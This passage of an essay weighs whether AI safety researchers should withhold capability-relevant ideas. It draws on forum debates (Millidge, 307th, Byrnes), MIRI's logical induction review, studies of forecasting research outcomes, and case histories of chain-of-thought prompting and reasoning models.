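Secrecy also makes it harder for newcomers to learn. In biosecurity, much of the thinking about dangerous information happens in private. Some people in the field have complained that newcomers depended on conversations with a large funder's staff, who had very little time, and that junior people ended up deferring to senior ones without understanding their reasons. A newcomer who has only learned to defer will be poorly prepared to judge a new case alone.

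Millidge also compared safety researchers with capability researchers, who share their work freely, have more experienced mentors and can usually test their ideas quickly. He concluded that safety researchers need to share at least as well to catch up. A reader replied that the aim is to close the gap between the two fields, and Leake later made a similar argument.

The case for openness depends partly on whether AI companies or safety researchers gain more from a typical safety publication. Millidge thought AI companies gain little from one more idea, because so many people have already looked for improvements and tested the obvious ones. Safety research is a small field with few results, so it may gain much more. This is a good argument about typical ideas, but it doesn't show that a rare and unusually powerful idea is safe to publish.

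### Secrecy as power inside an organisation

Access to secrets can become a mark of rank. In the organisations Millidge described, senior people see more of the secret work, and being chosen for a secret project shows that the leaders trust you. An employee with a possibly dangerous idea takes it to a manager, who decides how dangerous it is. This would be fine if the highest-status people were also the best judges of danger. But Millidge, who as head of research was near the top of such a hierarchy, thought status usually outweighed good judgement.

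Millidge also worried that leaders could abuse this excuse. If a leader says that the reasons for a decision are too dangerous to share, nobody can question the leader about them. Employees who aren't allowed to discuss their work with one another are less likely to notice a pattern of bad behaviour, and a manager can accuse a whistleblower of leaking. He presented these abuses as things a cynical person could do, and didn't accuse anyone of doing them.

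Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* shows how a secrecy policy can concentrate power without anyone meaning harm, since it gave Leahy knowledge of every secret project and the final say on who else could know. Someone had to know about every project, or two teams might have unknowingly done the same work. But that person doesn't also have to handle complaints. An organisation could let any employee take complaints to an appointed outsider who is allowed to see every secret project. This would protect staff better than a promise of good intentions, and would reveal the ideas to only one more person.

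Millidge also complained that secrecy between colleagues implies distrust, and asked why an alignment organisation would hire people it didn't trust. Conjecture's arithmetic about leaks is a partial answer, because an employer can trust everyone's motives and still want fewer people to know a secret.

### The argument against withdrawal

In October 2023, LessWrong user 307th attacked caution more broadly in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*. The post argues against "individual withdrawal", in which people who worry about AI give up useful activities because these might speed it up. It doesn't oppose laws that would slow everyone down or agreements between companies to pause.

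307th described three kinds of withdrawal:

- Capabilities withdrawal: people who worry about AI refuse to help make it more capable, so they don't work at the leading companies.
- Alignment withdrawal: researchers keep alignment results private, or avoid promising subjects that might also help developers.
- General withdrawal: people stay away from anything connected with AI, including investing in it, building applications and generating publicity.

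Each kind of withdrawal removes worried people from a place where they might have had influence. If they all leave the AI companies, the companies will carry on with staff who care less about the danger and hire fewer alignment researchers. Governments will also hear from an expert community that mostly isn't worried. 307th thought that alignment withdrawal widens the rift between worried researchers and AI companies, because the researchers withhold their results from the people who build the most advanced systems. Those people then can't use any safety methods the results contain.

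A commenter who described himself as an engineer said success requires three steps: somebody has to solve alignment, all the leading developers have to adopt the solution, and then everyone has to prevent others from building an equally powerful system without it. He doubted that a small group "carefully not talking to anyone else" could manage the first step, and was certain it couldn't manage the other two.

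Keeping a solution private only until it is ready, as a defender of secrecy might propose, may still leave AI developers very little time to understand an unfamiliar method, test it and rebuild their systems around it. Soares always expected MIRI to share its findings with developers eventually, but developers are more likely to manage these steps in time if they have followed the work for years, or employ people who have.

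307th also questioned Soares's argument from serial time. 307th wrote that researchers can't work out a theory of minds and goals separately from capability research, because they have to build systems and see how they behave to test the theory. If so, extra years without more capable AI would be worth less than Soares supposed. Another commenter sided with Soares, arguing that the best alignment work is theoretical and doesn't need large models.

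According to 307th, all this withdrawal slows AI progress only slightly, because many people who build AI don't believe it is dangerous and would continue even if every worried person left. 307th gives no figure and asks readers to make their own estimate. Suppose worried people would make up 5 per cent of the workforce advancing AI, and progress is proportional to the number of workers. If they all stay away, progress that would have taken ten years takes about ten and a half. At the 2 per cent chance per year used earlier for Soares's model, the extra six months would raise the chance of success by about one percentage point.

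That delay may not be minor if human survival is at stake, but it may not justify the loss of influence either. The figure is also for everyone avoiding all capabilities work. Researchers who only keep their alignment results private would probably cause a much smaller delay. The case against keeping alignment results private is therefore stronger than the case against avoiding capabilities work, although 307th treats both as parts of one mistake.

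### Replies to 307th

Steven Byrnes wrote the first and longest reply. He found the post annoying in places because it exaggerated, used mockery, and treated the alignment community as if everyone in it agreed. He restated its points in a neutral tone and accepted that all the costs were real, though some mattered more than others. But he objected to deciding in advance how they would balance out. He thought people should ask what a particular job or publication would do, and keep checking.

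Byrnes had good reason to complain that 307th's post caricatured opposing views. The post quotes two sources that warn about interpretability research, but Byrnes pointed out that neither wanted all of it to stop. He also doubted that everything MIRI withheld was alignment research, since an idea can be relevant to alignment without being mainly about it. The post also left out Byrnes's practice of waiting for somebody else to publish an idea, which he considered clearly beneficial in some cases.

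307th answered that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk. He argued that fear distorts their estimates, so they take seriously a vague chance of doing harm and dismiss an equally vague chance of doing good. Byrnes thought this was a really bad plan, because some actions speed up AI a great deal for a tiny safety benefit, and a person who ignores speed will never notice which ones. He seems right, since people whose estimates are too cautious have reason to correct them rather than ignore them.

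Other commenters disputed the claim about influence. One thought that warnings are more credible when they come from respected scientists outside the AI companies, such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, because their salaries don't depend on building AGI. 307th replied that both men had earned that respect by publishing AI research, and that the community now discourages such publishing. The commenter called this a straw man and knew of nobody who had argued against the kind of work that had won those two over. The commenter added that becoming that eminent takes decades, and expected AGI sooner. 307th agreed that much of their disagreement was about timelines.

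Another reader pointed out that expert opinion changes if many talented people decide that it is wrong to work on capabilities. This is true of people who resign publicly after a long career, but not of students who quietly choose another subject, because they will never be counted as experts.

One commenter also cited MIRI in support of 307th's argument. MIRI had a head start in AI safety but no longer led the discussion, and the commenter thought this was partly because it had published so little in the field since the mid-2010s. Someone else thought MIRI had made a reasonable bet by putting research before communication while it was still optimistic about that research. The example is weak evidence, because MIRI might have lost its lead anyway once large companies began hiring alignment researchers.

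### Claims that nobody can check

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should try to fail with more dignity. He said that MIRI had not solved the problem and knew it. A commenter named Jess, apparently the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, posted an edited private chat. In it, an anonymous participant said they had once assumed that MIRI had private information behind its short timelines, but now believed that its leaders were only repeating estimates to one another.

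Jess didn't go that far. She thought Yudkowsky and Soares expected AGI to come from new insights, and had believed they had some themselves. They kept them private because of the danger, so nobody could check their work, and "it looks like a lot of nothing from the outside". The chat includes no evidence about what MIRI knew, and Jess posted it only as a glimpse of a private conversation.

A commenter replied that anyone with a real secret of this kind would look the same. They couldn't prove they had it by publishing it, because the idea could help somebody build a world-ending machine. The commenter admitted that this lets people lie about their private insights without being caught, but still thought somebody should be able to fund such work. Yudkowsky had shown in his public writing that he understood the alignment problem, and supporters then gave him something like a professor's tenure.

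The same commenter wanted to separate funding from authority. Donors can reasonably bet that a secretive researcher will do good work, while everyone else declines to accept opinions or instructions that depend on work they can't see. This would also remove much of the power that worried Millidge. The commenter recognised that the separation is hard to maintain, because people tend to assume that someone who deserves money also deserves to be believed.

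Jess did not object to this kind of tenure. She listed three ways to give evidence of a secret without publishing it, each with a drawback. The owner can demonstrate what the secret makes possible, but competitors then learn that it can be done. The owner can let an independent person evaluate it in confidence, but that adds one more person who might leak it. Or the owner can do similarly impressive public work, which shows talent but doesn't show that the secret is real.

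Without such evidence, she thought outsiders should see almost no chance that a particular researcher's secrets were enough to produce AGI, since many people in AI claim to have such secrets. Suppose one such claim in a thousand is true. Honest and mistaken claimants would both stay silent, so silence leaves the chance at one in a thousand. If an independent evaluator approves 90 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones, approval raises the chance to only about 2 per cent. If one in twenty more modest claims is true, the same approval raises the chance to about 49 per cent. Independent checks are therefore much more useful for claims about ordinary technical improvements than for claims to know how to build AGI.

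The defence and the criticism are compatible, because a researcher who stays silent may still have good ideas, even though their silence gives other people no reason to plan around that possibility.

### Where openness stops

Millidge opened his essay by saying that some information is dangerous and that he was arguing against the overuse of secrecy. He thought a researcher who discovered a completely new technique that made training 100 times faster should generally not share it. He wanted strong evidence before anyone called an idea dangerous, including evidence that it worked in real systems at scale.

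The hypothetical researcher's training trick falls far short of Millidge's example, and she has tested it on only one small model. Under his standard, she would publish everything, including the part she would first show to a few people under Hobbhahn and Chan's standard.

Small savings add up. If 44 tricks each cut the remaining cost of training by a tenth, training becomes about 100 times cheaper, even though Millidge would not have withheld any of them. He could reply that capability researchers will find most of those tricks themselves, and that safety researchers would be worse off each time they withheld one.

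Byrnes agrees with Millidge that a few ideas are worth keeping secret, and thought some of their disagreement came from their different experiences. Millidge had worked closer to mainstream capability research, at a company that, as Byrnes understood it, wanted to be ahead of everyone else in some areas. Byrnes's alignment research mostly doesn't require him to be ahead in capabilities, so he loses less by keeping an idea to himself.

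## Can researchers tell which of their own ideas are dangerous?

To keep a dangerous idea secret, a researcher has to recognise that it is dangerous when she has it, usually before anybody has tried it on a large model. Leake doubted that people can do this, and thought it hard to know which ideas will make things better. Millidge thought researchers often can recognise dangerous ideas if they check.

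Several separate questions go into the judgement:

- Does the idea work?
- Does it still work on models as large as the ones AI companies train?
- Is it new to the people who build those models?
- Does it help them more than it helps people working on safety?
- Would anyone who could use it notice it and believe it?

An idea is close to harmless if it fails on large models, if developers already know it, or if nobody will notice it, regardless of how much it might help safety. Labels such as Conjecture's record who may hear about an idea, but whoever chooses the label first has to judge whether any of these conditions applies.

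### Millidge's four tests

Millidge wanted people to call an idea infohazardous only if they had strong empirical evidence that it met four conditions:

1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.
2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. The machine learning community doesn't already know about it.
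4. It has no implications for safety, so that publishing it would help only capabilities.

Taken literally, the fourth condition means that a method that made training 100 times faster would not count as dangerous if it also made networks slightly easier to interpret. Millidge can hardly have meant that, since he thought a researcher should generally keep such a speed-up private. A better test is whether the safety benefit is large enough to matter. He also left out whether anyone would notice the idea, although leogao's point that people ignore most ideas suggests that this often determines whether sharing one is dangerous.

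Millidge set the standard high because the "super infohazardous" ideas people described to him had so often been tried years earlier, with mixed results. He thought people missed the earlier work because they didn't plan to pursue ideas they considered dangerous, so a long literature search seemed like a waste of time. Even a long search might not show whether an idea is new, because researchers seldom publish failures. Several doctoral students may have already tried the idea and given up.

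He didn't count these cases, and he could judge only the ideas people were willing to describe to him. Someone with a really alarming idea may have told nobody. His experience is evidence that false alarms are common, but it can't show how often people overlook a real danger.

### Testing an idea is capability work

To get the evidence Millidge wants, a researcher has to build her idea and measure the results, which is the same work capability researchers do. Someone replying to Leake's post wrote that going out of your way to test a capability idea is an obvious sign that you are doing capabilities research. The same person added that people who are too scared to investigate their ideas go on believing the ideas are better than they are.

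A successful test also makes the idea more dangerous. Suppose the researcher with the idle components thinks her training trick has a 20 per cent chance of working on large models. If it works, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance it is new, and a 30 per cent chance a developer would act on an untested suggestion in a forum post. Multiplying these invented numbers gives a 3 per cent chance that her post would speed anything up.

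Now suppose she tests the trick on larger models, it works, and a thorough search turns up nothing similar. The first two chances are now close to 100 per cent, and a post with convincing results might have a 90 per cent chance of persuading a developer. Publishing is now about thirty times as likely to speed up AI, and she has a secret worth stealing. But by her own estimate, the trick will fail four times out of five, and then she can safely publish everything.

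Under a strict reading of Millidge's second condition, almost no one outside a large AI company could call an idea dangerous either, because few others can train models at full scale. An independent researcher can instead check whether the savings shrink as models grow. If the trick saves 10 per cent on a small model, 5 per cent on one ten times larger and 2 per cent on one ten times larger again, she probably doesn't need to keep it secret. If it saves 10 per cent at all three sizes, she has reason to be careful, even though she hasn't trained a full-sized model. It makes sense for her to search the literature first, since that gives developers nothing new, and to run experiments only if the idea survives the search.

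Experiments are also getting cheaper. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 24 human experts with 20 AI models on eight open-ended machine learning problems. Each expert or model chose the experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used that time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that give quick feedback, so their result doesn't extend to ideas whose effects take months to appear.

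A safety researcher who dislikes capability work can now have an AI agent do much of a test, but so can everyone else. As experiments become easier to run, leogao's argument that there are too many ideas to try gets weaker.

MIRI worries about what might follow "five or ten years after a given insight", which no quick experiment can test. Soares considered many insights near alignment to be "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". Millidge puts the burden of proof on the other side, presuming that an idea is harmless until somebody has evidence against it. An experiment can often show whether a practical trick is harmless, but it may take decades before anyone can show whether a theory is.

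### MIRI's review of logical induction

MIRI had to make this kind of decision in 2016 about logical induction, its method for giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Some numbers, for example, are so large that no computer could write them out. The first digit of such a number is fixed but unknown. In many families of these numbers, about 30 per cent start with a 1, so 30 per cent is a reasonable probability that a particular number does, until someone finds a way to calculate the digit. Scott Garrabrant wanted an algorithm that would reach probabilities like this by itself, and whose probabilities would become consistent with one another in the long run. By mid-2015 he had a separate algorithm for each goal, but no single algorithm that achieved both.

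Logical induction achieves both by treating probabilities as prices in a betting market. LessWrong's *Logical Induction* defines good beliefs as ones that are computationally hard to win bets against. If an algorithm kept giving a 50 per cent chance that each of these huge numbers starts with a 1, a gambler who noticed the pattern could bet against the algorithm every day and win unlimited money. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no gambler with limited starting money and a practical strategy can do this.

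In his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant writes that he had the main insight while walking to work in February 2016. The same day, he and Jessica Taylor showed that the basic method was possible. The team spent the next six months tidying the theory, and "over much of this time" they were unsure whether to make it public. The paper came out in September.

A commenter defending MIRI's secrecy later wrote on a forum that MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to disclose the result. The claim probably comes from Garrabrant's history, but in his account the six months were spent improving the theory, and the decision about publishing was open for much of that time. The safety review may therefore have delayed the paper by much less than six months, or not at all.

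Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted in 2018, said that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous, even though it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of rational choice, and she considered that case even more extreme.

In 2018, Soares said that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and no practical AI system seems to have come from it since. This is unsurprising, because MIRI (2016) explained in a public question session that its researchers cared less about whether a method could run in reasonable time than about how to solve a problem in principle, for example with unlimited computing power. The paper is now ten years old, the far end of the period Soares mentioned. But probability theory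 took much longer than that to contribute to machine learning, so the worry still has some basis.

The same session shows how much specialists disagreed about this line of work. Reviewers for Open Philanthropy had been unimpressed by some preliminary results that led up to logical induction, while Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thought the finished paper was important. Experts who disagree this much about whether a result matters are unlikely to agree on what other people will eventually build with it.

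MIRI's decision to publish the paper looks right, since no harm followed. But a reviewer who approved everything would have made the same decision. Testing whether such a review can recognise danger would require cases where it held back an idea that later proved dangerous, and nobody has published any.

### How well experts predict results

Several recent studies have measured how well people judge AI research ideas before trying them. They are relevant to whether a researcher can tell that an idea will work, though none was about dangerous ideas.

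In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers who work on language models and related systems to compare pairs of competing methods from published papers. One pair might be two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. The researchers read descriptions of the methods without the results and predicted which had done better on most of the tests in the paper. Five people with a background in the topic judged each of 45 pairs. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), about the same as guessing at random. The best performers on each topic were right 60 per cent of the time, but this overstates their skill because Wen and colleagues picked them using the same 45 pairs.

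With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34 to 64 per cent. They also spent an average of only nine minutes on each pair, and the ideas weren't their own. Even so, the result gives researchers little reason to expect that asking a few colleagues will settle the matter. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 69 per cent expected from five people tossing coins.

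This also weakens the case for voting. In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, a majority of five almost always made the right decision, but only because each person had an 84 per cent chance of being right. If each has a 55 per cent chance, a majority of five is right only 59 per cent of the time.

Language models can do better when trained on enough past results. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. It got 64.4 per cent of the experts' 45 pairs right, and 77 per cent of a larger set of 1,585. Without this training, leading models did no better than guessing. On 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, the trained system scored 63.6 per cent, which random guessing would match or beat about one time in twelve.

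Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs of research ideas. They trained a small model on most of the pairs, and it scored 77.1 per cent on the rest. GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1 per cent. A researcher could run a model that small on her own computer and get a rough second opinion without telling another person about her idea.

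A harder task is to predict how a new idea will turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and then wrote short papers. Human experts had proposed 19 of the ideas and a language model the other 24. One group of reviewers had scored the proposals from 1 to 10, and a similar group scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or the model had proposed them.

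| What reviewers scored | Average before the work | Average after the work | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Effectiveness of AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall quality of human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| Overall quality of AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the early scores predicted the later ones perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they didn't predict them at all. Reviewers predicted the human ideas' average effectiveness almost exactly, but they could hardly tell which of those ideas would work. They overrated the AI ideas by nearly two points. Si and colleagues found that reviewers often assumed a proposal's method would work when they scored it. One reviewer said that an idea's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out".

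These correlations are rough. With 19 human ideas, a correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. Reviewers also disagree about finished papers, which would lower the correlation even if some of them had good foresight.

People seem to be better judges of their own work after they have done it. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked researchers who had submitted several papers to a large machine learning conference in 2023 to rank those papers, and 1,342 did. Over 16 months, the papers that authors ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. Seventeen of the 22 most cited papers (77 per cent) were the first choice of at least one author. By comparison, at most 52 per cent of all the papers could have been somebody's first choice, because the citation data covered 1,527 papers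 and 797 authors. The authors' rankings also predicted citations better than the conference's reviewers did.

This is the best evidence that researchers can tell which of their own ideas matter. However, the authors had already seen their results and were only comparing their own papers with one another. Someone who correctly identifies her best paper may still not know whether it is important. Only about 4 per cent of the first-ranked papers received more than 100 citations. *Rejoinder* (2026), a response to comments on the same experiment, advises caution about authors' predictions of how their papers will do, because optimism is unavoidable and authors have reasons to exaggerate.

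Thinking of an idea may give no special insight into whether it will work. In *rTaste* (2026), six leading AI models each read a recent paper, proposed small follow-up experiments and forecast the results. Although they had done their own reading and searching, their forecasts were not measurably better than those of a model that saw only the paper and the written proposals. Humans may be different, and each condition ran only once. But according to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), most AI research agents also decide which ideas to keep by trying all of them, rather than by predicting which will work.

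### Rare and unusually powerful ideas

All these studies are about ordinary research. Si and colleagues tested prompting techniques small enough to try within three months, and Wen and colleagues compared methods that had already appeared in the same paper. A very large improvement, such as training a model 100 times faster, should be easier to recognise than a small one, at least once somebody has tried the idea.

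A powerful idea may not look special before anyone tests it. The reply to Leake about testing capability ideas also gave examples from the history of deep learning. Batch normalisation and Adam, now standard techniques for training networks, both worked, but arguably not for the reasons their inventors gave. A great deal of clever work on Bayesian neural networks, which keep track of their own uncertainty, turned out to be of little use. If inventors can be wrong about why their technique works, they will struggle to foresee what other people will do with it.

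The rarity of dangerous ideas makes the problem worse. Suppose that one idea in 1,000 is seriously dangerous, and that a judge classifies both dangerous and harmless ideas correctly 77 per cent of the time, as the best trained models do on a much easier question. For every 1,000 ideas, the judge would wrongly flag about 230 harmless ones and still have a 23 per cent chance of missing the dangerous one. Keeping all 230 secret would do a lot of harm to safety research. Using the judge to decide which ideas to investigate further would do much less.

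### Three invented ideas

The tests give different results for different kinds of idea, such as a prompt trick, the training trick with the idle components, and a new theory.

| Question | Prompt trick | Training trick | Theory of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Perhaps slightly | Yes, on one small model | Mathematicians can check the proofs |
| Does it work at scale? | Anyone can test it on a leading model | Unknown, though a trend would help | There is nothing to run |
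| Is it new? | Probably not | Perhaps a variant of a known method | Probably |
| Whom does it help more? | Both sides, a little | Developers, though it came from a safety finding | Nobody can say yet |
| Would developers notice? | Only if the gain were large | Yes, if good results came with it | Probably not for years |

**The prompt trick.** A researcher studying honesty asks a model to list the ways its answer might be wrong before it commits to one. The model's score on 200 mathematics problems rises from 70 to 74 per cent. That is eight more correct answers, which could easily be luck. She can rent several leading models for an afternoon and try thousands of problems, so this is the one case where an outsider can get all the evidence Millidge asks for. The record of similar ideas suggests that she will be disappointed. In Si and colleagues' study, prompting ideas from human researchers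 averaged 4.8 for effectiveness, on a scale where 5 meant mixed results.

Millidge would publish this trick, and Hobbhahn and Chan presumably would too. Leake would still object, however small the effect. But the researcher shouldn't approve it merely because it is a prompt trick. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also began as a way to word a request, and it greatly improved models' performance on some problems. Anyone who approved it because of its category, without measuring its effect, would have missed that it was unusual.

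**The training trick.** Developers already know methods that build a network up in stages or stop updating parts of it during training, so the researcher's trick may already be known. Suppose instead that it is new and cuts a tenth off the training cost of every model she can afford to train. If the saving holds for the largest models, the trick is probably better than the median conference paper. But she has no evidence at that scale, and the finding behind the trick is useful for safety, so it still fails two of Millidge's tests for withholding an idea, and he would let her publish. Hobbhahn and Chan would still share it with a few readers first, and Leake would keep it private.

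By this stage they would all agree on most of the facts, including that the trick probably saves about a tenth. They would still disagree about how much harm a saving of that size does, and another experiment wouldn't settle that.

Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem about when an AI system's separate learned habits will merge into a single goal. The theorem might help people recognise dangerous systems, or it might eventually show someone how to build more effective ones. It fails Millidge's first two tests for a dangerous idea because there is nothing to measure, so he would publish it. Hobbhahn and Chan would be wary of such a basic insight and would show it to a few readers first. Soares and Leake would hold it back. Nanda would clear it in a minute with a quicker test, since it gives a capability researcher no direct help.

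Logical induction is a precedent for publishing the theorem and probability theory for worrying about it, but there are too few similar cases to say which is typical. The mathematician could at least help whoever faces the next such decision by giving someone a sealed forecast to open later. She would write it before publishing or withholding the theorem, and state what she fears the theorem will lead to, how likely she thinks that is and by what date. If MIRI had done this in 2016 and released the forecast now, researchers could compare its specific fears about logical induction with what happened over the following ten years.

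## Would someone else soon find the idea anyway?

Hiding a dangerous idea may achieve little, because someone at an AI company may think of it next month or may have been using it since last year. Some people conclude that secrecy is pointless, but Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion and waits to publish because he expects someone else will.

AI safety researchers disagree about counterfactual delay, which is how much later AI progress happens if the person who finds an idea withholds it rather than sharing it.

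### How much time silence buys

A simple model gives a sense of the sizes involved. It is only illustrative, and all the inputs below are invented.

expected delay = *p* × *s* × *T*

Here *p* is the chance that the idea works and is new to developers, *s* is the fraction by which it would speed up their progress, and *T* is the time until others would find it on their own. If the researcher publishes today, developers progress faster by *s* for time *T*, which gives them a lead of about *s* × *T*. They keep that lead even after the point when they would have had the idea anyway. Multiplying by *p* accounts for the chance that the idea doesn't work or that developers already know it.

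| Idea | *p* | *s* | *T* | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untested hunch | 0.02 | 1% | 180 days | 52 minutes |
| The training trick, tested on one small model | 0.1 | 2% | 365 days | 17.5 hours |
| A large gain with good evidence | 0.5 | 10% | 730 days | 36.5 days |

For the training trick, *p* combines the earlier guesses of a 20 per cent chance that it works on large models and a 50 per cent chance that it is new. Cutting training costs by a tenth would speed up progress by less than a tenth, since developers also need data, tests and better designs. The figure of 2 per cent for this speed-up is a guess.

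The longest delay in the table is about a thousand times the shortest, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 25. Two people who disagree moderately about each input can therefore reach very different views on secrecy. At the 2 per cent chance per year used earlier for Soares's model, a delay of 36.5 days corresponds to about 0.2 percentage points, and a delay of 52 minutes to about 0.0002 percentage points.

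The formula leaves out several things that matter:

- Gains can compound. If developers build on an idea, *s* may start at 1 per cent and grow to 10, and anyone who finds the idea later has to work through the same follow-ups.
- Secrets leak. Suppose ten colleagues know an idea and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of letting it slip. The secret will last about two years on average. If outsiders would also take about two years to find it, the two risks together cut *T* to about one year.
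- Other people may also be withholding the idea. If safety researchers are a tenth of those likely to find it and all of them keep quiet, *T* rises by only 11 per cent. If they are half, as they might be for an oddity that only interpretability tools reveal, *T* doubles.
- Some ideas give a one-off gain and don't make later research any faster. Once everyone has such an idea, nobody is ahead, so silence delays only the systems that developers build before then.

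A community that withholds 100 ideas like the training trick gains 73 days, if the delays simply add together.

Some of the time lost by speeding up AI may be regained later, even if nobody keeps the idea secret. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where ARC Evals began, guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better language-model agents would slow later progress by half a day, because developers would otherwise make the same easy improvements in a rush once more money arrived. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 of a day. At half a day, the 36.5 days in the table become about 18.

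If a developer is going to publish a training trick in three weeks, hiding it until then gives almost no protection, but it also delays other safety researchers by only three weeks. The argument that someone will soon find an idea anyway therefore doesn't settle whether to publish it.

The two periods can differ, though, which is a problem for Byrnes's rule of waiting. Silence stops delaying a company once it finds the idea privately, but safety researchers keep losing out until somebody publishes it. Suppose a company discovers the idle components in six months and keeps the saving a trade secret for three years. The researcher's silence would have delayed that company for six months and kept her finding from other safety researchers for three and a half years.

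### Chain of thought, 2020 to 2022

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model shows its working, is a well-documented case of several people finding the same capability idea. OpenAI described its GPT-3 language model in May 2020 and began giving outsiders access in June. According to Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, people outside the company independently came up with the technique several times within two months of the release, and people inside had discussed it before training GPT-3. In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were sharing examples of a character solving a sum correctly after they asked it to show its working.

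Anyone who thought of the idea that June and kept it secret would have protected it for a few weeks at most. But it took much longer for the technique to spread:

- In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which recommended getting a model to break a problem into steps.
- In November 2021, Nye and colleagues published *Show Your Work*, in which they trained models to write their calculations on a "scratchpad".
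- In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google gave the technique its usual name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A later version of the paper reported that showing Google's largest model eight worked examples raised its score on school mathematics problems from 18 to 57 per cent.
- In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that merely adding "Let's think step by step" raised a model's score on one arithmetic test from 18 to 79 per cent.

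About 18 months passed between the players' posts and Wei's paper. Christiano thought the idea hadn't spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and because the technique didn't yet work very well. Wei and colleagues found that the technique helped very large models but did little for small ones, which supports the second explanation.

Supporters of openness can argue from this gap that another forum post would hardly have mattered, since users described the technique in public for a year and a half while most developers ignored it. Supporters of secrecy can reply that *T* should be measured up to the point when somebody shows convincingly that an idea works. A safety researcher who had tested the technique carefully on a thousand problems in August 2020 might have brought its wide use forward by more than a year. If the technique speeds up AI progress by 2 per cent, holding it back for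 18 months delays AI by about 11 days. The true figure is probably lower, because nobody could have got such good results from the models of 2020.

One side seems right about sharing the idea, and the other about sharing evidence for it. The idea was almost impossible to keep secret, but good evidence for it was scarce for a long time. This fits leogao's reply to Leake.

### Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

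OpenAI had much better evidence to hide when it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model with reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to produce long chains of thought before answering. It published graphs showing that the model's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think. But it didn't explain the method in detail, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

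| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a preview of its own reasoning model | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen team releases a reasoning model that anyone can download | 77 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its full model, R1, and describes how it trained it | 130 |

R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with the 79.2 per cent DeepSeek reported for the full version of o1. The main method was simpler than many people had guessed. DeepSeek gave a model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right. DeepSeek also reported that two more elaborate approaches, scoring every step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, had not worked well for it. Within a week, a small group at Berkeley produced a similar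 effect in a much smaller model that played a number game, for about $30 of computing.

A rich company with strong reasons to keep its method secret kept it from the public for only a little over four months. An independent researcher is unlikely to keep an idea from the public for longer when several companies are actively looking for it.

However, this interval starts when OpenAI showed publicly that the method worked. Reuters had reported in November 2023 on Q*, a secret OpenAI project that the company later renamed Strawberry and that led to o1. R1 came out 14 months after that report, and OpenAI must have had the idea before then. For most of those 14 months, no rival released a comparable model. This suggests that the demonstration revealed much of the secret, as Bostrom warned that demonstrations can.

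It is hard to be sure how much o1 helped DeepSeek, because DeepSeek was already close to building a reasoning model. In February 2024 it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, so it might have built one at about the same time even if OpenAI had said nothing. The dates show how long it took to copy a known success, but they give only an upper limit on that help.

Saying "I can cut your training costs, but I won't tell you how" could be a poor compromise for the researcher with the training trick. If people believe her, they will know the saving is possible and start looking for it.

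### What physicists hid in 1939 and 1940

Nuclear physicists tried twice to keep results from Nazi Germany. In January 1939, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, the process might sustain itself and make a bomb possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and raised the possibility of keeping such results out of the journals.

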